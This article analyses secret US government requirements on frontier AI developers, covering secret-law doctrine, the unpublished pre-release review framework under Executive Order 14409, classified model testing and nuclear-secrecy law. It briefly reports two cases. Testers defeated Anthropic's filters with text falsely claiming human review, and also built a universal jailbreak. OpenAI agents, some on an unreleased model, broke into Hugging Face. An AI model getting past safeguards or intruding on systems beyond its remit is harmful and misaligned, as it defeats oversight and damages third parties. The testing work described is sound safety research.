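# Secret government requirements on frontier AI developers and how they can be checked

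## What counts as a secret requirement, and the rules on publishing law

A secret requirement is a duty or condition that a government imposes while keeping some essential part of it from the public: the text, the threshold, the name of the party it binds, the legal basis or the supporting evidence. Governments have used such requirements for decades in surveillance, telecommunications, nuclear power and transport security. They have recently begun applying them to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

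In June 2026 President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directs a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, to develop a framework for reviewing new models. Under the framework, developers give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. A developer may therefore have to meet a condition that neither the public nor its competitors can read. Some of its own staff may be unable to read it too, because the government restricts classified information to people who need it for their work and hold a security clearance, which an engineer who trained the model may well lack.

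### What a government can withhold

The review framework is an example of a secret text. A government can also publish the text but keep the threshold secret. Anyone can read Executive Order 14409, but the cyber benchmark officials use to decide which models it covers is classified. Officials can also conceal who a requirement applies to. A company that receives a national security letter, an FBI demand for customer records, is often forbidden to tell anyone that the letter exists. A secret legal basis is harder to notice, because the statute is public and only the government's interpretation of it is secret. From 2006, the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk under such an interpretation, and the public learned of it in 2013. Finally, officials can keep the evidence secret, such as the test results that persuade them to restrict a particular model.

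If the threshold is secret, a developer cannot plan, which is why De Mooy wants companies to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the resulting model. If the evidence is secret, the developer cannot argue that officials made a mistake. If the requirement's recipient is secret, legislators and journalists do not know whom to ask.

It also matters whether the public knows that a secret requirement exists. In *It's Time to Come to Terms With Secret Law*, published by Just Security, Ohio State University law professor Dakota Rudesill distinguished deep from shallow secrecy. A law is a shallow secret if people know that it exists but not what is in it, and a deep secret if they know neither. The review framework is a shallow secret, while a private letter to one company is a deep one if nobody ever announces it.

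Lawyers use an older and narrower term, "secret law". *The New Era of Secret Law* (Goitein, 2016) counts as law any government pronouncement that officials treat as binding and that sets a standard for future conduct. Goitein calls it secret if the public cannot see it, even when some members of Congress can, because legislators have less reason to scrutinise the executive when their constituents are not watching. Her definition excludes one-off instructions but probably includes a letter telling a single company that it needs a licence for every future export of a model, since a rule can apply to a very small class. The term "requirement" also covers one-off instructions and demands that are not formally law.

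### Orders, contracts and requests

A binding order rests on a statute or a power that a statute grants, and a company that disobeys it faces a penalty. A contract term binds a company because the company accepted it, usually in return for government business, and a company that breaks it may have to pay damages or lose the contract. A voluntary request carries no penalty of its own, but it can be very hard to refuse when the government making it also controls export licences, public purchasing and emergency production powers.

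The pre-release review is formally voluntary. De Mooy points out that a president cannot create new mandatory regulations or licensing regimes by executive order unless Congress has already granted the power. In her account, the process nonetheless relied on government pressure for its first eight weeks, with developers "likely calculating that resisting costs more than complying". She presents this motive as an inference, but in the same period the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, which showed other developers what its other powers could do.

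According to Goitein, a federal appeals court held that an agency's action has the force of law if it looks binding on its face, or if the agency applies it in a way that indicates it is binding. The test is somewhat circular, as she notes, but a developer could use it to argue that a "voluntary" review is compulsory in practice. The developer would need evidence of how officials treated companies that declined, which will be hard to find if nobody knows which companies officials approached.

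An argument of that sort is a challenge, in which someone asks a court or an appeal body to decide whether the rule is lawful. An auditor takes the rule as given and checks whether officials applied it as written and whether it works, for example whether two similar models got the same treatment and whether the benchmark flagged the dangerous models. Both kinds of check are needed, because officials may consistently apply a rule they had no power to make, and a lawful rule may still fail to protect anyone.

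An auditor mainly needs the text, the threshold and a record of past decisions, while a developer challenging a decision needs the legal basis and the evidence in its own case. De Mooy argues that a developer "cannot meaningfully challenge a determination it does not understand". She proposes that officials give each developer a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard, with narrow redactions, and let it appeal to a different authority.

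### The duty to publish

The idea that rulers must publish their laws is ancient, and most legal philosophers who have considered it agree with it. Lon Fuller, whom Goitein discusses, accepted that ordinary citizens rarely read the law. He thought publication worthwhile even if only one person in a hundred read it, because that person can criticise the law and notice when officials disregard it. His argument applies fairly well to AI, because the very few people who could evaluate a cyber benchmark are the ones whose criticism would be useful.

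In the United States, the duty to publish law became detailed only when federal agencies began making large amounts of law themselves. In the early twentieth century, no statute required agencies to publish their regulations, and Goitein notes that the government even brought cases to the Supreme Court under regulations that did not exist or that it had already revoked. Congress responded with the Federal Register Act of 1935, which created an official daily gazette, then with the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966.

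The central provision today is section 552(a)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. It requires each agency to publish in the Federal Register its rules of procedure, its "substantive rules of general applicability", its general policies and its general interpretations of law, along with every amendment. If an agency does not publish a rule that it should have published, it may not require a person to resort to that rule, and the rule may not adversely affect that person in any manner, unless the person has "actual and timely notice" of its terms. In *Anderson v. Butz* (1977), a federal appeals court ordered refunds to food stamp recipients because the agency had failed to publish as required.

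A second provision covers material that need not appear in the Federal Register, including final orders in individual cases, unpublished policy statements and staff manuals that affect the public. Agencies must make these available for inspection electronically. An agency may use such a document against a private party only if it has indexed and released it, or if that party has actual and timely notice of its terms.

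The Federal Register Act has a similar rule, 44 U.S.C. § 1507. A document that the government must publish is not valid against a person who doesn't actually know about it until officials have filed it and made a copy available for public inspection. Once they file it, the law generally presumes that everyone the document affects has notice.

Beyond these statutes, the Constitution's Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts understand due process to include fair notice, which means that people must be able to find out what the law forbids before the government punishes them for doing it.

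### Why telling one company may be enough

These protections all concern notice to the person affected, which leaves a large gap. If an official gives a developer the full text of an unpublished rule, the developer has actual notice and can no longer use the statutory bar to resist the rule, even though the public still doesn't know about it. If the rule is of general applicability, the agency has arguably broken its duty to publish, but the developer, the one party with an obvious reason to complain, can no longer do so on this ground.

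The government may not need to rely on that, because a letter to a single company is arguably not a rule "of general applicability." If so, section 552(a)(1) never required publication. The procedure for making new rules is similar. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule making* (2014) provision, section 553, an agency need not publish notice of a proposed rule if it names the persons subject to it and serves them personally, or if they otherwise have actual notice. Congress meant this to keep the Federal Register free of notices to particular parties, such as a named railway whose rates were under review. The section also exempts military and foreign affairs functions altogether. FOIA's exemptions, the first of which covers properly classified material, apply to the duty to publish as well as to requests for documents.

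A developer that cannot see the threshold is in a better position to object, because the statutes refer to notice of the *terms*. If officials tell a company that its model is covered but not what score made it so, the company can argue that it was notified of a result and not of a rule. Customers and would-be users also have an argument. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations have early access to models under review, and that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. An organisation left off the list might argue that an unpublished rule has adversely affected it. But it would first have to show that the government applied a rule rather than making a series of individual choices, and the government could still argue that the rule is classified.

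### What officials may and may not classify

Classification is the usual legal ground for keeping a requirement secret, and its limits come mainly from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, an undated guide to the FOIA exemption for classified records, describes it as the current governing order. A president can replace an executive order by signing a new one, so anyone relying on the 2009 text should first check for a later order.

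Under section 1.1 an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have classification authority. The government must own, control or have produced the information, or someone must have produced it for the government. The information must fall into a listed category, such as intelligence methods, technological matters relating to national security, or the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. A benchmark written by the NSA could meet all four conditions. A developer's private test results, made for its own purposes and never under government control, would not meet the second, although nuclear information falls under a separate statute.

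Section 1.7 bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. The ban on restraining competition is especially relevant where a government decides which firms may use a powerful model first. An improper purpose would be hard to prove, since the official's reasons are likely to be in the classified file.

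Two lesser-known provisions may be more useful. When classified material makes up only a small part of a document, officials should put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so a framework with one sensitive threshold need not be entirely secret. Under section 1.8, "authorized holders" who believe in good faith that a classification is improper can challenge it, with protection from retribution and a right of appeal to an interagency panel. A cleared employee of an AI company could presumably bring such a challenge, but someone without access to the document could not.

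The system leans towards secrecy in practice. Goitein cites estimates by current and former officials that the government could safely release between 50 and 90 percent of what it classifies. She also finds that courts almost never overturn a classification. Agencies withhold unclassified rules too. For example, the guidelines for domestic FBI investigations are unclassified, but the Justice Department never printed them in the Federal Register and for years did not publish them anywhere.

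### The argument over secret law

*Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (Rudesill, 2015) found secret law in all three branches of the US government. Rudesill's later brief, *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government*, found that Congress appears to have given legal force to 94 classified addenda to defence and intelligence bills over 36 years. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues opinions that bind the whole executive branch, and Goitein found that at least a fifth of those issued between 1998 and 2013 were classified.

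Rudesill noticed that nobody had set out a full case for secret law, so he wrote one. The first argument is that secret activities need rules, and that rules tailored to secret facts will guide officials better than vague public ones. The second is that law and fact may be so closely linked that publishing the law would reveal the operation. The third is that the public may already learn enough through congressional committees, inspectors general, the press and even leaks. Having worked in all three branches of government, Rudesill takes these arguments seriously. In a later essay for Just Security, he credited the officials who write secret law with a good-faith wish to bring legality to "the darkest corners" of national security.

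Goitein replies that authors who know they must publish can keep legal analysis apart from sensitive detail. General rules rarely contain names, dates or targets, and the laws on wiretapping have always been public without making wiretaps useless. She also warns that a small group writing law unobserved can do it badly, and cites the Justice Department's secret memos permitting the torture of terrorism suspects. The memos were so poor that Jack Goldsmith, who took over the responsible office in 2003, withdrew them.

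She also disputes the actual-notice argument that secrecy is harmless as long as those who must obey a rule can read it. She answers that law also affects the rights and interests of people who don't have to obey it, and that outsiders improve a law by criticising it. I see no way around this for AI, because a cyber threshold that is too high puts people at risk who never hear of it.

Rudesill would keep some secret law, but only if it stays within public law as the public understands it and does not create crimes or otherwise impose duties on the public. Rudesill would also have officials publish a notice of each new secret rule, giving its subject, issuer and expiry date. Goitein would go further and ban secrecy outright for some categories, including pure legal analysis and any interpretation that claims to free the executive from a statute. For the rest, she would allow secrecy only if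 disclosure were highly likely to cause serious harm.

Most of this literature concerns rules for spies, soldiers and officials. Requirements on AI developers bind private companies, which brings them close to the kind of secret law that even Rudesill, the more accommodating of the two, opposes. There is a good case for keeping some parts of these requirements secret. Publishing the questions in a cyber benchmark could show attackers what to attempt and let developers train their models to the test. It is much harder to justify secrecy about the legal authority behind the test, the length of the review or the right of appeal. De Mooy observes that export-control law already works this way, since the government has long published thresholds such as encryption key lengths while classifying its methods of assessment. A good public threshold is harder to write for AI. The usual candidate is the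 amount of computation used in training, but she concedes that it is only a screen, because developers can add dangerous capabilities afterwards with little computing power.

### Five questions for every case

The cases differ in country, industry and legal form, but the same questions apply to each.

1. What is secret, and from whom? A threshold that the developer knows and the public does not raises different problems from one that the developer cannot see either.
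2. What makes the requirement binding: a statute, a contract, or the prospect of what the government might do with its other powers?
3. Who checks that officials apply it as written, and that it works?
4. Who can contest it, before whom, and with access to how much of the evidence?
5. When does the secrecy end? Under Executive Order 13526 the default is ten years, and officials can extend it to twenty-five. Rudesill and Goitein both suggest four, with renewal only if current officials take responsibility for it. Ten years is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

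## Classified testing of AI models and the law of nuclear secrecy

The US government was testing unreleased AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers before Executive Order 14409. Officials use the tests to find out whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon. Most of the secrecy around the tests comes from the agreements or from an official's decision to classify something. But US law treats much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons as secret by default, even when the person who has it never dealt with the government.

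### How a classified test works

The developer first gives officials access to a model. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the main US testing unit. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will look harmless whether or not it could answer them, so testers need a version that answers. They can then test the safeguards separately. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave government testers models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents and live scores from its filters.

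Officials with security clearances then question the model. A well-aimed question about a weapon can reveal which step its designers found hard, so officials may classify the question. Classified tests need a secure environment because questions typed into the developer's ordinary service could end up in logs that uncleared employees read. The answer key can be just as sensitive, since only someone who knows how the weapon works can tell a plausible mistake from a working design.

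How much a developer learns after a test varies a lot. In the safeguard tests, Anthropic learned enough to make specific repairs. For example, government testers found that text falsely claiming a human had already reviewed a request could get past the filters, and Anthropic fixed the flaw. The testers also built a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats safeguards across many different requests, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response. For the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409, Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, presumes that companies will learn their own models' scores, though developers without clearances may not. A score alone gives a developer little help in fixing a problem, and a developer that receives nothing can't tell whether the test was sound.

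### The American agreements

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, then a new unit of NIST. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would have access to major new models before and after release, and the parties would jointly research how to measure and reduce risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements".

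The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST added that the parties to the earlier agreements had renegotiated them to reflect the administration's directives. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

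NIST did not attach the agreements to either announcement. It also did not state the legal form of the 2026 agreements, how early a developer must hand over a model, who sees the results, whether officials may ask for a delay, or what happens if a company withdraws. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes participation as voluntary and notes that Congress had not passed any of the draft bills to give the center a permanent legal basis. A developer that withdrew would therefore probably face no direct penalty, but its withdrawal would be conspicuous because all five of the leading American developers take part.

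Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, works with the center under a cooperative research and development agreement. Federal law lets agencies withhold some commercially sensitive results of such research, but for no more than five years. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the partnership's first product, DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale withheld the questions so that models could not learn them in advance, but it released the results of testing about 30 models. The models were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. They usually answered even the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous.

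The government could publish a classified benchmark's method and range of scores while withholding the questions. This would not suit every field, since spies might use a high score on a nuclear benchmark to decide which model to steal.

The center's reports used to give outsiders some idea of what its tests found. In June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the center to stop publishing assessments while the government implemented the new executive order, though testing continued. White House officials also told it to remove the announcement of the May agreements, although NIST had sent out the same text in a bulletin.

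In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The reports had not resumed by 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent head, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move there. Supporters of the change hope it will bring the center influence and money. Critics worry that officials will alter or mute its findings. Without published reports to compare, outsiders would find it hard to notice.

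### What Britain publishes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models by voluntary agreement, and no British statute requires developers to submit them. Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI the same filters to attack. The British government has published broader memoranda of understanding with AI companies, including one with OpenAI in July 2025 that is expressly not legally binding. These memoranda describe cooperation in general terms and do not set out the conditions of individual tests.

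AISI has published a range of results. In May 2024 it reported what five leading models could do, identifying them only by colour names that did not reveal their developers. That November AISI and its US counterpart published a joint evaluation of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a month after its release, and named the developer. Funding may partly explain the difference between the two bodies since then. ABC News puts the American center's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's.

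Some joint work reached the public only through the companies. NIST (2025) described the two institutes' security tests of OpenAI and Anthropic systems but referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the improvements that followed. Anthropic's post is unusually specific, but it covers weaknesses that the company had fixed or was using to improve its defences. A reader can't tell whether the testers found others. If they did, Anthropic may have left them out because describing an open weakness would help attackers.

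### Restricted Data

Secrecy about nuclear weapons applies whether or not anyone has agreed to it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Data stays in this category until the government declassifies or removes it.

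This reverses the rule in Executive Order 13526, under which information is open until an official classifies it. Unlike the order, the Atomic Energy Act does not require that the government own or control the information. The Act covers "all data" and makes no exception for private work, so the government has claimed that it also covers what private citizens work out for themselves. Lawyers call such data "born secret", although the phrase does not appear in the Act. The order's time limits do not apply to Restricted Data, so it can stay secret indefinitely.

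The criminal provisions are narrower than the definition of Restricted Data. A person commits the main offence by disclosing such data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data that way. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment with intent and ten years without it. A developer would not automatically commit this crime if its chatbot revealed a weapon secret that nobody at the company recognised. Its legal position would be much worse if it carried on after officials had warned it. The Act also lets the government seek a court injunction to prevent a disclosure.

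The government has rarely asserted this power over private work. In 2001 the Department of Energy announced in the Federal Register that it had classified parts of SILEX, an Australian company's laser process for enriching uranium, as privately generated Restricted Data. Because the notice was public, the restriction was a shallow secret rather than a deep one. The case also fits poorly with the theory of automatic secrecy, because nobody knew which details the department considered secret until it made a decision.

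A language model could in principle combine facts from published papers into a detail of nuclear weapon design that the government has never released. Under a literal reading of the Atomic Energy Act, that detail would be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it. Courts do not appear to have considered whether this reading applies to machine output.

### United States v. Progressive

A federal court in Wisconsin considered a closely related question in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had used published sources and interviews to piece together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print it to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The government sought an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act.

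Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. Eight years earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different because the papers were historical and no statute had authorised an injunction against them. He also thought that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the right to publish, but that wrongly allowing it would be far worse because it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

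The magazine argued that a foreign government could find whatever a freelance writer had found, and that the phrase "all data" was too vague and broad to restrict speech. It also had trouble contesting the facts, because the government filed some of its evidence in secret and defence lawyers who obtained clearances to read it could not discuss it freely with their clients. During the case, a researcher found a report containing sensitive weapon details on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. The government replied that officials had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place.

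In September 1979, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by the computer programmer Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court decided whether the government may suppress what a private person derives from public sources, and a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

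Both sides of an AI case could use this history. A developer could argue that the injunction failed to contain the information, and that a model trained on public text resembles Morland more than a spy. The government could answer that Morland wrote one article as part of a political argument, while a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and correct a bomb-maker's errors. Such help has a weaker claim to protection as speech, although students also use the same model to learn physics.

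### The nuclear tests of Claude

Developers who don't know nuclear secrets can't reliably tell whether a model is revealing them. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team.

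Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts e-mail. The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts generated from the NNSA's examples. It generated more than 300 of these, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

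The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Every error was a missed concerning prompt, so the 5.2 percent of concerning prompts it missed were 3.8 percent of all prompts. Concerning prompts therefore made up about 73 percent of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2), which leaves only about 80 benign prompts out of about 300. With so few benign prompts, the classifier's true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4 percent, by the 95 percent confidence limit.

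Even a small rate of false alarms could matter, because almost everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear topics is harmless. Suppose ten in every 10,000 nuclear conversations were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest. It would catch nine or ten dangerous conversations and flag about 100 innocent ones. Anthropic also did not say whether it tested the final version on new prompts. If it reused prompts that had guided its adjustments, the score would probably be too favourable.

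By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a limited amount of Claude traffic, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, but a second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running. Anthropic judged that the classifier performed well on real conversations but gave no error rates for them.

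No law required Anthropic to build the classifier, and the company offered to share its approach with other developers. For users, however, the classifier works somewhat like a secret rule, because they cannot read the criteria that a government agency helped write for flagging their conversations. The NNSA and Anthropic checked the classifier themselves, and both had a stake in its success.

### The national security memoranda

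President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, had a classified annex that, according to the public text, covered sensitive matters including adversaries' use of AI. In the public part, Biden asked developers only for voluntary cooperation. He made the AI Safety Institute their main point of contact and told it to seek tests of at least two frontier models before release. He assigned the classified testing to other agencies. The NSA would test models for cyber risks, and the Department of Energy would test them for nuclear risks and could use Restricted Data to do so.

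President Trump signed a replacement on 5 June 2026, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) provides for a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September. It does not require anyone to announce that the annex is finished, so readers cannot tell from the public text alone whether one now exists.

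The public text imposes its main requirements through government contracts. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that the military or intelligence agencies depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that normally replaces its models every few months, or cuts off customers who break its rules, would have to give up some of that control. In its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's broad policies to become contract requirements.

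As far as the law permits, agency heads must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with those policies. The memorandum does not define such a pattern. Agencies may grant waivers for up to a year. They report these waivers to two presidential assistants, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress or the public.

Outside these contracts, the memorandum requires less of companies. Agencies are to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced models from theft and copying, and may offer them threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and help with vetting staff. The NSA and other agencies must also write standard methods for testing AI in national security systems, which the government will publish only "where appropriate". A company selling to these agencies may therefore have to pass unpublished tests.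 The memorandum gives the company no right enforceable in court, so the company would have to challenge a failed test or a cancelled contract under the contract itself or general procurement law.

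## The unpublished framework for reviewing AI models before release

Executive Order 14409 grew out of concern about one model's hacking abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos, a model with advanced cyber skills, only to selected partners at first, so that they could strengthen their defences. By 20 May the White House was drafting an order, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). Under the draft, officials would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models" and assess them before public release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that President Trump called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. He signed the order on 2 June.

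The order takes up only three pages of the Federal Register. Officials have not published the framework they wrote under it, and nearly everything outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources.

### The steps in section 3

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials sixty days to build a test and design a process around it. The order assigns the work to the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They must consult several White House offices and NIST. De Mooy describes the group as led by the NSA, though the order names the Treasury first.

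The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good a model is at advanced cyber tasks. Officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order gives no figure or list of tasks, and it is unclear whether the threshold must be classified too. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, pointed out that the order never defines "covered frontier model". Since the test covers only cyber skills, a model that was useless for hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would presumably fall below the threshold.

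The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own result. The order provides no appeal, and section 5 rules out any right a company could enforce in court. The NSA has the expertise to judge a model's hacking skills, but it may also want to use them. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use the review to look for both offensive and defensive applications.

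The order then describes what a developer can do under the framework:

1. It can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to thirty days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.
3. It can work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that will receive the model early and use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

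Under the order, the two sides "collaborate" on choosing partners, but it does not specify who decides if they disagree about one. Some of the partners should be quite small. A separate provision directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protects developers less than it appears to, because officials can still use powers that other laws give them, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think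 tank, calls the administration's actions "a stark contradiction" of the clause. The actions are certainly hard to reconcile with the clause's spirit, but its wording does not cover export controls, so a developer could not have relied on it.

The president also gave up little power by including the clause, since creating a licensing scheme requires a statute. According to an analysis published by Just Security, the order invokes no such statute, and the courts would quickly block any attempt at licensing.

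### When the thirty days run

Under section 3(b) of the order, the government gets a model for up to thirty days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself the first trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service reads the provision correctly, but many accounts state that the thirty days come before the model's public release, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

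The order is therefore designation, government access, trusted partners and finally the public. Only government access has a time limit. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March, the NSA takes ten days to designate it, officials use their full thirty days, and the trusted partners then get three weeks of early access. The public gets the model on 1 May, two months after the developer finished it, even though nobody has exceeded the limit. The developer could save some time by asking for a designation during training, but it would still be wrong to plan a public launch for day 31.

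The May draft may have contributed to the confusion, since Axios described the draft's reviews as coming before public release. Officials may also have changed the timetable when they wrote the framework. Reporters have described a thirty-day "pre-release" review under the framework, but outsiders can't tell without the text whether those reports repeat the common misreading or describe a real change.

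### A private briefing

On Monday 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", the previous Saturday. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On Tuesday White House staff went over the framework with companies, and three sources said the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

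Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those attending. But according to a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. The White House called the framework complete, but Forlini described the companies as reviewing a draft and could not establish whether it was final.

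Even the companies that took part may not have a copy. In September, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the White House had shared a draft and companies had proposed changes, but that the companies were now "essentially relying on memory". If so, two developers could remember the agreement differently. A developer would also find it hard to show that officials had departed from the framework, or to notice if they later changed a sentence.

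### What reporters learned about the contents

None of the details in this part comes from a published text, and some of them may be wrong or out of date.

Nolan reports that the framework covers models that are closed, show "state-of-the-art" capabilities and present a risk to national security. A closed model's developer keeps control of it and lets customers use it through a service. Her source said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The order, by contrast, mentions only a cyber benchmark. The framework may therefore cover risks that the order does not, such as help with biological weapons, but it would leave out open models, which the order does not exempt. It is unclear how the framework's criteria fit with the NSA's classified threshold.

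Officials also reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes the test more realistic, since a model can change a lot late in training. But developers then learn of problems when a delay is most expensive.

The review involves officials from various parts of the administration, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The models would sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who had used them. These arrangements would help carry out the order's rules on cybersecurity and insider risk. They make sense because holding sensitive details of so many models in federal systems could make those systems a target, as the Congressional Research Service warns.

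Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the thirty days, but did not specify whose employees. Nolan thinks this probably means the developer's own staff, which would make it a much more demanding condition than anything in the order. Developers often use new models internally for months before releasing them, and rules about release don't cover that use. The danger became obvious in July, when OpenAI agents, some of them running on an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Limits on staff access could reduce this risk for a month, but they might also slow down the engineers who have to fix any problems the reviewers find.

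Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, appear to be exempt. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. This leaves room for a review before release, which officials told companies on 4 August they were considering, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The technical case for including open models is fairly strong, because a company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it later but cannot recall an open model once people have copied it. However, many of the open models that worry US officials come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which have little reason to submit them. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the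 US government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that."

The framework reportedly has no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News adds that neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview.

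### The limited release of GPT-5.6

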